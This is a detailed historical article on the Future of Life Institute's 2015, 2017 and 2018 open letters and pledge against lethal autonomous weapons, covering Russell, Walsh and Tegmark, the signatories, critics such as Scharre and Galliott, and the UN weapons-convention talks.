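# The Future of Life Institute's campaigns against lethal autonomous weapons, 2015–2018, and who organized them

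## The organizers and the 2015 letter from AI researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hosted two open letters and a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, did most of the organizing. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers signed the first letter in July 2015, company founders signed the second in 2017, and the pledge followed in 2018.

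A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks people without further human intervention. Opponents call such weapons "killer robots". A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person still decides what it hits. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article about his years in the campaign, Russell compares this autonomy, which he thinks requires neither self-awareness nor ill will, to that of a chess program. People write and start the program, but it picks the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its targets from what its camera records after launch, which the operator could not see when sending it out.

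Some weapons were already close to full autonomy in 2015. In an NPR interview carried by GBH (2015), Russell described sentry robots in the Korean Demilitarized Zone that can track a person two miles away and shoot accurately at that range. The robots have two modes, only one of which requires a human to approve the shot.

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* explains that the treaty regulates incendiary devices, blinding lasers and other arms that states regard as excessively harmful. Talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the rest, and they did not agree to set up a formal working group until December 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental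 organizations, began work in April 2013 and presses governments for a treaty banning the weapons. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 250 member organizations in over 70 countries.

### Russell, Walsh and Tegmark

Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He had also worked for more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He sat on a regional committee of Human Rights Watch, which emailed him in February 2013 to ask him to support a new campaign against killer robots. The email puzzled him, because Human Rights Watch had spent four decades investigating atrocities committed by humans and was now worried about robots that might shoot children for playing with toy guns. Russell replied by suggesting a professional code for computer scientists that would forbid designing algorithms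 that can decide to kill people. He thought any normal person would agree to it.

Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, came to the subject at about the same time. He told the New York Times in 2019, in an interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, that he had been reading about military robots since 2013 and had noticed that few of his colleagues thought about them. Those who did placed them far in the future. Walsh thought it would take only a small technical step to remove the remote pilot from the drones flying over Afghanistan. UNSW (2015) called him an "accidental activist", a label he has used for himself ever since.

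Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contributed the support of an organization, FLI. In January 2015, FLI had held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and published its first open letter on AI, which was more general. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that by August it had chosen 37 research teams to share $7 million for work on AI safety, with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. FLI also had experience collecting signatures from scientists and already had contacts among journalists.

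### Geneva, April 2015

The CCW invited Russell, as an AI expert, to its second meeting on lethal autonomous weapons. He was to clarify what "autonomy" meant, assess whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them.

Russell disagreed with his own side about feasibility. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said such weapons might arrive in 20 to 30 years, but his robotics colleagues told him 18 months at most. Russell reached his answer by looking at the components. Small quadcopters could already fly through narrow windows in formation. Software for self-driving cars could pick out and follow people on video, and programs for multiplayer games could make tactical choices. Guns and explosives small enough to carry were on the market. He reasoned that someone only had to put these parts together, and that the result could be less reliable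 than a self-driving car, which must not make mistakes, because a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army.

Russell then argued that autonomous weapons would end up as cheap weapons of mass destruction, an argument that runs through everything the three organizers did afterwards. He labels his reasoning speculative. A drone needs a pilot, so the number of drones an attacker can use depends on the number of trained people available. Autonomous weapons remove that limit. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all. The weapons could also choose their victims by age or ethnicity. Most critics had warned that robots would hit the wrong people, but Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic mistake,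 and he doubted that moral appeals would move governments that distrust one another's morals. He appealed instead to their self-interest, because states with strong conventional armies have the most to lose from such weapons.

The talk pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not the Americans or the British, whose support Russell most needed. He suspects that they wanted to keep their military lead over any enemy who might develop AI weapons, but he reports no conversation that confirms this. He and the other supporters of a treaty in the AI community concluded that presentations would not be enough, and three months later they released a public letter.

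### Who wrote the letter

Accounts of those three months differ slightly on who did what. NPR reported in launch week that the letter was Russell's idea and that FLI organized it. Communications of the ACM (2015), the magazine of the main professional society for computing, called Russell "one of the primary authors". UNSW said in October that Walsh had helped draft it. Walsh wrote in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) that he had helped "instigate" and publish it.

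Walsh later described a smaller role for himself. In the NZ Herald interview, he recalled organizing a debate on the weapons at a scientific conference in 2015, after which Tegmark asked him to help circulate a letter. The conference may have been the January meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Texas, where Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, presented Human Rights Watch's case for a ban to AI researchers. Walsh told the journalist Michael Brooks only that "some people" had asked him to collect signatures from colleagues. Journalists gave him more credit. Brooks introduced him as the driving force behind the letter, and two years after the launch, Vice's *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating a Terminator* named him as the letter's author.

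The practical jobs are better documented. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) web page lists Walsh as the contact for journalists who want the press release and Tegmark as the contact for administrative questions, and says FLI is responsible for hosting the letter, checking signatures and managing the list. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) wrote only that FLI had "helped organize" it. None of these accounts names everyone who worked on the text or says who wrote which part. The long extract that Tegmark gave to Gizmodo from the chapter on weapons in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) covers the arguments but not the drafting. The evidence supports describing Russell as the letter's originator and a main author, Walsh as a contributor to the draft and the letter's chief promoter, and Tegmark as the host who brought Walsh in, but it doesn't support calling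 any one of them the sole author.

### The argument

Russell and Walsh presented the four-paragraph letter on 28 July in Buenos Aires, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Reporters had it a day earlier. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) dates the letter's release to Monday 27 July.

The signatories begin by saying that AI has reached the point where deploying autonomous weapons is feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. Russell had given the same judgment in Geneva. The timing matters to their argument because diplomats would have no reason to hurry if the weapons were thirty years off.

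The signatories think a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, and they expect these weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons do not need expensive or scarce materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expect the weapons to then reach the black market, and eventually terrorists, dictators and warlords. They consider them ideal for assassination, subduing a population and killing members of a chosen ethnic group. They acknowledge the standard argument that machines would spare soldiers' lives, but worry that this would also make wars easier to start. They treat this debate as secondary to whether an arms race begins.

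In the third paragraph, the signatories write that most AI researchers have no wish to build AI weapons, just as most chemists have no wish to build chemical weapons. Nor do most AI researchers want others to tarnish the field by doing so and set off a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. Chemists, biologists and physicists supported treaties against the worst uses of their sciences, and the signatories present themselves as following that example. They conclude by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

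The letter's argument is weakest where it moves from the risk of an arms race to the call for a ban. Scarce materials make nuclear weapons hard to build, and they also give inspectors something to count. If autonomous weapons need nothing scarce, the same fact that makes them dangerous also makes a ban harder to verify. Walsh conceded part of this in The Conversation on the day of the launch, writing that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon and that terrorists would ignore a UN protocol. He argued that a ban would stigmatize the weapons enough to keep regular armies from using them and arms companies from selling them, so a terrorist group would have to build its own. He cited the example of blinding lasers. A UN protocol against them came into force in 1998, and no arms manufacturer sells them, though the technology is still used in eye surgery. This is a fair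 precedent for the claim that a ban can work before a weapon spreads, but it may not apply to a weapon that armies want much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

### What the ban would not cover

The signatories expressly exclude cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The word "offensive" also excludes defensive systems, such as the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The ban would still permit other military uses of AI, many of which the signatories say could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians.

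The letter does not define the two terms that set the scope of the ban, "autonomous" and "meaningful human control", beyond its opening phrase about selecting and engaging targets. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that this was deliberate, because there were "many shades of grey" and loose wording left room for the bargaining that always comes at the end of a negotiation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in its 2018 statement to the CCW, published by Human Rights Watch (2018), that requiring meaningful human control "is the same thing as a prohibition", provided the control is truly meaningful. But a government with a weaker standard for what counts as meaningful could accept the phrase and continue building the weapons.

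The word "offensive" is also a problem. Russell and Walsh both used the Korean sentry robot as their example of a machine that can kill on its own, but it guards a border. On a natural reading it is a defensive weapon, so the ban they were asking for would not cover it.

### The signatures

Walsh's launch article reports more than 1,000 leading researchers in AI and robotics, and Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) adds nearly 1,000 people from other fields. A day after the launch, Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. A later update to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) gives 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other endorsers as of 15 January 2016. In 2022, Russell gave figures of 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others. Researchers made up about 15 percent of the signatories in both early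 2016 and Russell's count. FLI's page now shows a total of 34,378. FLI says that it checks every published signature by email, among other means, and marks as verified those it has confirmed through direct contact or a public declaration.

Most of the press coverage went to Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but other signatories mattered more for the letter's purpose. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed with 21 of his engineers and scientists. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Eric Horvitz, managing director of Microsoft Research, signed too. All three ran laboratories whose work an army might want. Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, also signed, as did 14 current or former presidents of AI and robotics societies by Tegmark's count. This lends some support to Russell's remark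 that almost the entire leadership of the field had signed.

Some of the famous signatories had ties to FLI, which hosted the letter. A copy of the letter from Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as co-founders of FLI. Musk was paying for much of FLI's research program; Future of Life Institute puts his contribution at $10 million. He and Hawking had also backed FLI's letter of January 2015. These ties make the celebrity signatures slightly weaker evidence of independent opinion, but have no bearing on those of the thousands of researchers lower down the list.

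### The critics of 2015

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, replied within days. He had already called a pre-emptive ban a mistake in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, his answer to a report by that group. He now argued that nobody would be able to prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, and that they might do better than soldiers. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes his comparison with self-driving cars, in which he says that if a car is even 5 percent safer than you are, you should let it drive. In the quoted passages he also argues that robots could follow rules of engagement, and that sensors can tell whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. If robots could reduce casualties, he suggests, then perhaps there is a duty to develop them.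 The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued along similar lines in August, in a piece posted by Georgia Tech (2015), and called an outright ban premature.

Tegmark answered this kind of argument in *Life 3.0* with two questions. If a ban would be hard to enforce, why would it be easier to make sure that an enemy's robots are perfectly ethical? And if the soldiers of civilized nations follow the laws of war so badly that robots would improve on them, why would dictators and terrorists follow those laws so well that they would never misuse robots? This is a good answer to anyone who offers ethical robots as a remedy for proliferation, but a weaker one to Ackerman's narrower point that a law-abiding army might kill fewer civilians with good robots than without them. Russell answers that point better. He writes that the promise of fewer civilian deaths assumes armies will use autonomous weapons about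 as often as they use drones, and in similar settings. More users and more wars could easily outweigh any gain in accuracy.

Jai Galliott, who studied military robots, had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but came to oppose a ban. *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott 2015) calls the letter misguided and perhaps reckless. Galliott argues that no robot kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. He adds that navies already have such weapons, for instance the automatic guns that defend Australian ships against missiles, and nobody objects. He also claims that the signatories really fear sentient robots, which he says will never exist, and that UN bans are nearly useless, since people still lose legs to newly laid mines.

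Walsh answered Galliott's four points in order two weeks later. He said that the Korean sentry robot has a mode in which no human approves the shot, and that ship defense guns are defensive, while the letter concerned only offensive weapons. Nobody had mentioned sentience, he said, and stupid robots would be bad enough. He defended bans by noting that states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty against them, and that stigma had limited the use even of weapons that some states kept. Walsh has the better argument on sentience and, mostly, on the record of bans. The two meant different things by human intervention, since Galliott was talking about responsibility for the killing and Walsh about the decision to fire. Walsh also complained, correctly, that Galliott never said where an arms race would end, which was the letter's main point. But Walsh overstated his support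 by counting the US Department of Defense as backing a ban "for the time being". In October, UNSW reported that he named the United States among the countries resisting one.

Sean Welsh refused to sign for a different reason. In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (Welsh, 2015), he argues that the signatories wanted researchers to avoid being tainted by military work, and that this was bad history and bad policy. Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park served signals intelligence, so if military use tarnishes a field, AI "was born tarnished". Welsh also listed questions the signatories had left out: whether a robot can tell a civilian from a combatant, whether it can judge if an attack is worth the innocent lives it will take, and who is responsible for its mistakes. He saw these as research problems that AI researchers were best placed to work on, and he wanted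 experiments done before policy was set.

Russell had in effect answered the charge of retreat before Welsh made it. He told Communications of the ACM that the letter commits its signatories only to supporting a ban, and that a person could consistently argue for a ban while working on AI weapons to defend a country against a larger aggressor. That is a correct reading of the text, although the paragraph about tarnishing the field plainly lends itself to Welsh's interpretation. The letter's omissions of arguments about accuracy and accountability do not look like an oversight, since Russell had already decided not to lead with those arguments in Geneva. Solving the problems they describe would not have reassured him, because he was most afraid of a swarm that identifies its victims perfectly.

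Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark wrote a response with Russell and Walsh. In *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark 2015), he thanked Wallace for disagreeing publicly and invited readers to join the discussion.

By then the organizers had turned their attention back to the diplomats. In October 2015 Walsh went to New York to speak at a side event of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, at the invitation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He named the United States, Israel, Britain and China as reluctant, along with the arms manufacturers. CCW members were due to decide by consensus on 13 November whether to continue their talks.

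## The 2017 letter from company founders to the United Nations

The CCW's members agreed to set up a formal working group on 16 December 2016 at their Review Conference, which sets the treaty's future work about every five years. Under the first decision in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, would meet for ten days in 2017 and then report back. Amandeep Singh Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, would chair it. Earlier groups of this kind had led to negotiations on new CCW protocols, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016). The first session could take place in April only if the funding was available by 1 March; otherwise it would move to August.

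The decision needed the consent of Russia, the only country to say no explicitly. Throughout 2016, Russia argued that a formal group was premature while states had no agreed definition of the weapons. *Moving forward in 2016* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016) reports that the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, went to Moscow in September to argue for the group, and that Russia relented at the conference. China said there for the first time that it saw a need for a new international instrument, and five more states joined the call for a ban, bringing the total to 19 (Human Rights Watch, 2016).

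### Did the 2015 letter bring about the formal talks?

Walsh said in August 2017 that the researchers' letter had "helped push this issue up the agenda" at the UN and had helped start the formal talks. The first claim is more plausible than the second.

The UN took up the issue in 2013, two years before Russell and Walsh presented their letter in Buenos Aires. That May, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council for a moratorium on developing the weapons, and in November the CCW's members agreed to start talks. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, says in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that a dozen participants in the April 2015 meeting urged the CCW to set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked for one at the same meeting, three months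 before the letter was presented.

The number of states that raised autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee grew after the letter, but at nearly the same rate as before it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), counted at least 32 that October, up from 23 in 2014 and 16 in 2013. The coalition attributed the strong support to its own outreach, which included the briefing at which Walsh spoke. The Netherlands wanted to go a step further, with an expert group, and gave the two years of CCW talks as its reason.

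The CCW's members did not take that step in November 2015. They agreed only to a third informal meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) records, though this time they allowed the participants to make recommendations by consensus. In April 2016, the participants recommended the expert group. The letter had little effect, if any, on governments in the months when it was most famous.

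In their final document, the CCW's members welcome the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 but do not mention the 2015 letter, and FLI is not among the organizations listed as attending. Kane comes closest to crediting the letter, writing that the events of 2015, including the letter, encouraged advocacy organizations and that bodies such as the World Economic Forum took notice, but does not connect it to the decision of December 2016. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, writes that the weapons had drawn widespread media attention "particularly since" the letter, but says they began rising on the UN agenda in 2013.

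The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also had some influence on the letter. Its review of the year, *2015* (2015), credits talks by its members to AI researchers, including one by Heather Roff at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, with helping to pave the way for the letter. It also counts more than 1,800 media articles about the letter. Walsh's first claim is therefore plausible if it means the letter raised awareness of an issue that was already gaining attention, but there is no good evidence for his second claim.

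### Why founders, and why that Monday

In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh said he wanted a second letter to show that the companies bringing AI and robots into people's lives shared the researchers' concerns, and to add momentum to the UN talks. Until then only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy was the first to sign the new letter.

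It is less clear how Walsh found the others. FLI's page has instructions for companies that want to join to write to him at his university address. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* includes an early list of signatories with eight Australian companies, more than from any country except the United States and Britain. This suggests he started with people he knew.

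Walsh released the letter on Monday 21 August 2017 in Melbourne, at the opening of IJCAI, where he sat on the conference committee. The expert group was supposed to hold its first session in Geneva that day, but Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to chair the CCW's annual meeting, had cancelled it on 30 May because several states had not paid their dues. In *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mainly blamed Brazil, which owed 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties and had last paid its CCW dues in 2010. Schmitt (2017), in *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks*, reported that even the November session depended on sufficient funds.

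Walsh had almost three months' notice that the Geneva meeting was cancelled. The founders mentioned the cancellation in their letter and urged governments to "double their efforts" in November. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that people should be angry that the talks had stalled over a few hundred thousand dollars. The cancellation probably made a better news story than an ordinary opening session would have.

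FLI had a smaller part in this letter than in the first. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), FLI's own article, says that Walsh "organized and announced" it. The engineering faculty at his university wrote the press release, which FLI reposted as *Killer robots* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). FLI published the letter and still keeps the list of signatories, which does not include Tegmark. Russell signed as the founder of a company called Bayesian Logic and gave the press office a statement about "vast swarms of lethal microdrones".

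### What the founders asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is about as short as the researchers' letter and more polite. In it, the company founders say they feel "especially responsible" because others may turn their technology into weapons. They welcome the expert group, praise Gill's appointment and offer their engineers' technical advice. They ask governments to look for ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilizing effects.

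The founders then warn of a "third revolution in warfare", in which armed conflict would be larger than ever and too fast for humans to comprehend. They say despots and terrorists could use the weapons against innocent people, and hackers could make the weapons behave in unintended ways. They end by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

The letter does not contain the word "ban", or the terms "offensive" and "meaningful human control", which set the limits of the ban in the 2015 letter. Yet the press release begins by announcing that 116 founders urge the UN to ban the weapons' use. The word "ban" is also in Conn's headline at FLI and in UNSW's, *World's tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots* (2017). Morris (2017) told Fortune's readers that the letter was "more circumspect" than the press release, but the headline, *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call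 for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, went further than either.

Some signatories wanted a ban. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that a ban was probably the best way to limit the weapons, and Gariepy and Russell each called for one in the press release. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, compared the weapons to biological and chemical arms. For most of the others, a signature shows only that they were worried and wanted governments to act. A founder who preferred a code of conduct, or a rule that a human must approve each attack, could honestly have signed the letter. Its loose wording may have helped Walsh collect names, but it makes the letter poor evidence that the industry supported a ban.

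Gariepy, the first person to sign the letter, conceded a good deal to critics who doubted that anyone could verify a ban. When IEEE Spectrum asked him whether a purely technological ban was realistic, he said he had not found any feature that both turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one and is easy for an outsider to audit. He proposed fail-safes that would record who authorized a system to use lethal force. These would not stop a machine from choosing its targets, but they would leave someone to hold accountable. He also hoped the UN talks would establish that war should not be fought with autonomous weapons, which could restrain governments even without a ban.

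IEEE Spectrum was unimpressed by the second letter and found little tangible progress since the first. It also printed the doubts of Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed the first letter in 2015. Williams still found state-sponsored killer robots terrifying, but feared that a ban would keep Australia from building defensive ones while other countries ignored it. The letter she signed had exempted defensive weapons. Kane wrote in May 2018 that, as far as she knew, nobody had taken up the founders' offer of technical advice.

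### Who signed, and how many

Elon Musk, founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla, was again the best-known signatory. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed for DeepMind, Bengio for Element AI and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of deep learning, for Nnaisense. The founders of Universal Robotics, which makes industrial robot arms, and of Aldebaran, which made the small humanoid robot Nao, also signed. Geoffrey Hinton appears on FLI's current list but not on the Campaign's early copy, so he seems to have signed later.

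The press release describes the companies as worth billions of dollars and employing tens of thousands of people. Tesla and SpaceX presumably account for much of that, since most of the others are young firms making products such as robot baristas and bionic hands. A few have closer ties to the letter's subject. Junyang Woon, who founded Infinium Robotics in Singapore, had been a naval warfare officer, and FlyH2 Aerospace in South Africa builds unmanned aircraft.

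None of the big arms makers signed the letter. Morris named Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems as companies that already had autonomous weapons or their precursors available or in development. Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon are also absent from the list, and Google is there only through DeepMind. No company on the list is from Israel or South Korea, two countries with advanced military robots. A founder's signature also does not always bind a company. For example, Alain Garnier signed as founder of ARISEM, a firm that the French arms maker Thales had bought. The founders promised nothing about their own products, so they gave up little by signing.

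The number of signatories differs from source to source, mostly because people were counting different things at different times:

| Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW press release, August 2017 | 116, from 26 countries | Founders |
| Conn, August 2017 | Nearly 100 | Companies |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, end of 2017 | 126, from 28 countries | Founders and directors |
| FLI's page today | 110 | Lines on the list |

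The Campaign's early copy has exactly 100 lines of signatories and includes Latvia and New Zealand, the two countries missing from the press release. It lists Suleyman twice, once alone and once with Hassabis, whom the press release does not mention. Hassabis probably signed just before the launch, after the press office had finished its count. FLI's list has 110 lines but names just under 140 people, because co-founders share a line.

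### *Slaughterbots*

Russell, meanwhile, had concluded that letters could not correct the public's idea of autonomous weapons. Journalists kept illustrating articles about them with the Terminator, which made people think that the weapons were science fiction and that the danger was a machine that becomes conscious and hates humans. He wanted to show the public the danger he had described in Geneva in 2015. He made *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, with writers and filmmakers at the effects company Space Digital and money from FLI.

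In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows an audience a tiny quadcopter that finds a person's face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull, then boasts of what a large order could do to a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell says at the end that the film shows the results of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

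The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots screened the film for diplomats in Geneva on 12 November 2017, the day before the expert group finally met. Russell recalls that the Russian ambassador angrily asked after his presentation why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Opponents of the weapons had used almost the same estimate in 2015. Russell points out that a Turkish manufacturer with government ties had unveiled its Kargu attack drone earlier in 2017.

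Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, counted 86 countries at the meeting. Gill wanted the problem to be better understood before anyone discussed solutions. According to Kane, the United States and Britain said it was too early for a ban, and Israel cited the "futuristic nature" of the weapons. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration and a non-binding code of conduct. Walsh told a side event that the arms race was already under way, and that his only worry was whether states would ban the weapons now or "wait for people to die first", as AFP reported in *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). A week later, the CCW's members agreed to ten more days of talks in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

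The film did better with the public. It had more than two million views by the end of the year, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2017* (2017). Russell was pleased to see its images begin to replace those of the Terminator in the press. Many of his AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real. The same review reports that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda endorsed a ban that November, but it does not attribute their decisions to the film or to the founders' letter.

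### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had led the Pentagon working group behind the US directive on autonomy in weapons. He responded to the founders in September in *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*. Later, in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

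Scharre accepted that the technology exists, but he considered four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He noted that the US government was already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He argued that a ban would not keep terrorists from building crude versions, and he doubted that it would even cover the weapons in the film, because they discriminate rather well between targets.

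Russell and Tegmark replied in January 2018, together with Conn and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They thought Scharre's doubts about bans were inconsistent with the historical record, and called it wishful thinking to expect more security from an unregulated arms race.

Scharre is right that the film is a poor forecast, since its worst scenes require all four assumptions to hold at once. His case against a ban is less convincing. Terrorists can build a few dozen crude drones in a workshop, but an attack that kills half a city requires a factory, and a treaty could keep governments from ordering the weapons. Chicken wire might protect a building, but it does little for people in the street. Accurate targeting would not reassure anyone who shares Russell's fear of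 selective mass killing.

In his final reply that February, Scharre pointed to 13 homemade drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He expected such attacks to become larger and more autonomous, and eventually to involve swarms, but he did not think non-state groups would cause destruction on a mass scale. In a passage that CNAS (2018) put on its website, he added that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will respond. DSIAC, a US Defense Department information center, reprinted part of the reply.

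## The 2018 pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons

On 18 July 2018, at IJCAI in Stockholm, Tegmark announced a third document, whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, manufacturing, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The AI researchers who signed the first document in 2015 and the company founders who signed the second in 2017 had asked governments to act, but promised nothing about their own work. The 2018 signatories also called for laws, and made their promise because none existed yet. Tegmark said he was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action".

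### Who organized it

Conn wrote in FLI's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), that FLI organized the pledge and that Walsh was "another key organizer". Australian Defence Magazine (2018) also called Walsh a co-organizer. Neither account explains how he and Tegmark divided the work or describes any role for Russell beyond signing.

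It is not known who wrote the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is dated 6 June, six weeks before the launch, and FLI presumably collected signatures in between. Since the launch, FLI has updated the list of countries below the pledge but has not changed the pledge itself. Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, listed 26 countries that backed a ban as of launch day. FLI's page now lists 30, adding El Salvador, Jordan, Morocco and Namibia.

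### The text

The signatories begin by asking citizens and leaders to "distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI" in military systems, which concedes that some uses are acceptable. They then argue on moral grounds that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine", because other people, or nobody, would be to blame for what the machine decided. Peter Asaro, an ethicist in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, explained this worry in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). To convict a commander of a war crime, prosecutors have to prove intention, which is usually the hardest part. A commander who sends out a weapon without knowing exactly what it will do can easily hide what he intended.

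In 2015 the signatories had put the arms race first, and Russell doubted that moral appeals would move governments at all. But the moral argument matters more for a pledge than for a petition. The risk of an arms race gives governments a good reason to sign a treaty, but it gives an engineer little reason to turn down a job that somebody else will take. If it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill, the engineer should refuse the job even if somebody else will take it.

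The pledge's second argument, the "powerful pragmatic argument," is that the weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual" because they remove the "risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. The earlier letters did not raise attributability. Walsh explained in the podcast that capturing a weapon will not show who launched it, and there is no radio signal to trace back to a base, so a government could attack and deny it. The signatories add that a single group acting alone could start an arms race, and that the world lacks the "technical tools and global governance systems" to manage one. They want governments to stigmatize and prevent such an arms race.

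The signatories next call for "strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons". The word "ban" appears only in the later sentence about countries. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry* nevertheless described the signatories as calling for a global ban. That is a fair reading of "laws against", and it fits the pledge better than it fits the founders' letter, but a signatory who wanted only strict regulation could also have accepted this wording.

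The pledge covers four activities and bars signatories from building the weapons even if they trust the army not to use them. It is broader than the position of at least one government on FLI's list, China, which came out in April 2018 for a ban only on using the weapons. Mary Wareham said China was the first country to get an asterisk on the Campaign's list. Walsh thought a ban on use alone did not go far enough, since an army that has the weapons may end up using them, by accident or otherwise.

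### What the promise covers

The pledge describes the weapons only as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Conn's press release defines them more fully as weapons that can pick out and kill a person without anyone making the final decision to use lethal force. Conn excludes today's drones, which humans control, and systems that only defend against other weapons.

Under this definition, the pledge does not cover remotely piloted drones, because a pilot decides whom to kill. A signatory could design one for an arms company without breaking the pledge. Missile-defense systems are also excluded, even those that fire by themselves, because they shoot at missiles rather than people. The pledge does cover a swarm of small drones that searches a building and kills the armed men it finds, however accurate it is.

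Conn's definition also fixes a flaw in the 2015 letter. The word "offensive" in the letter seemed to exempt the Korean sentry robot, which guards a border. Under Conn's definition, the robot is a lethal autonomous weapon when it is in the mode that needs no human approval, because its targets are people.

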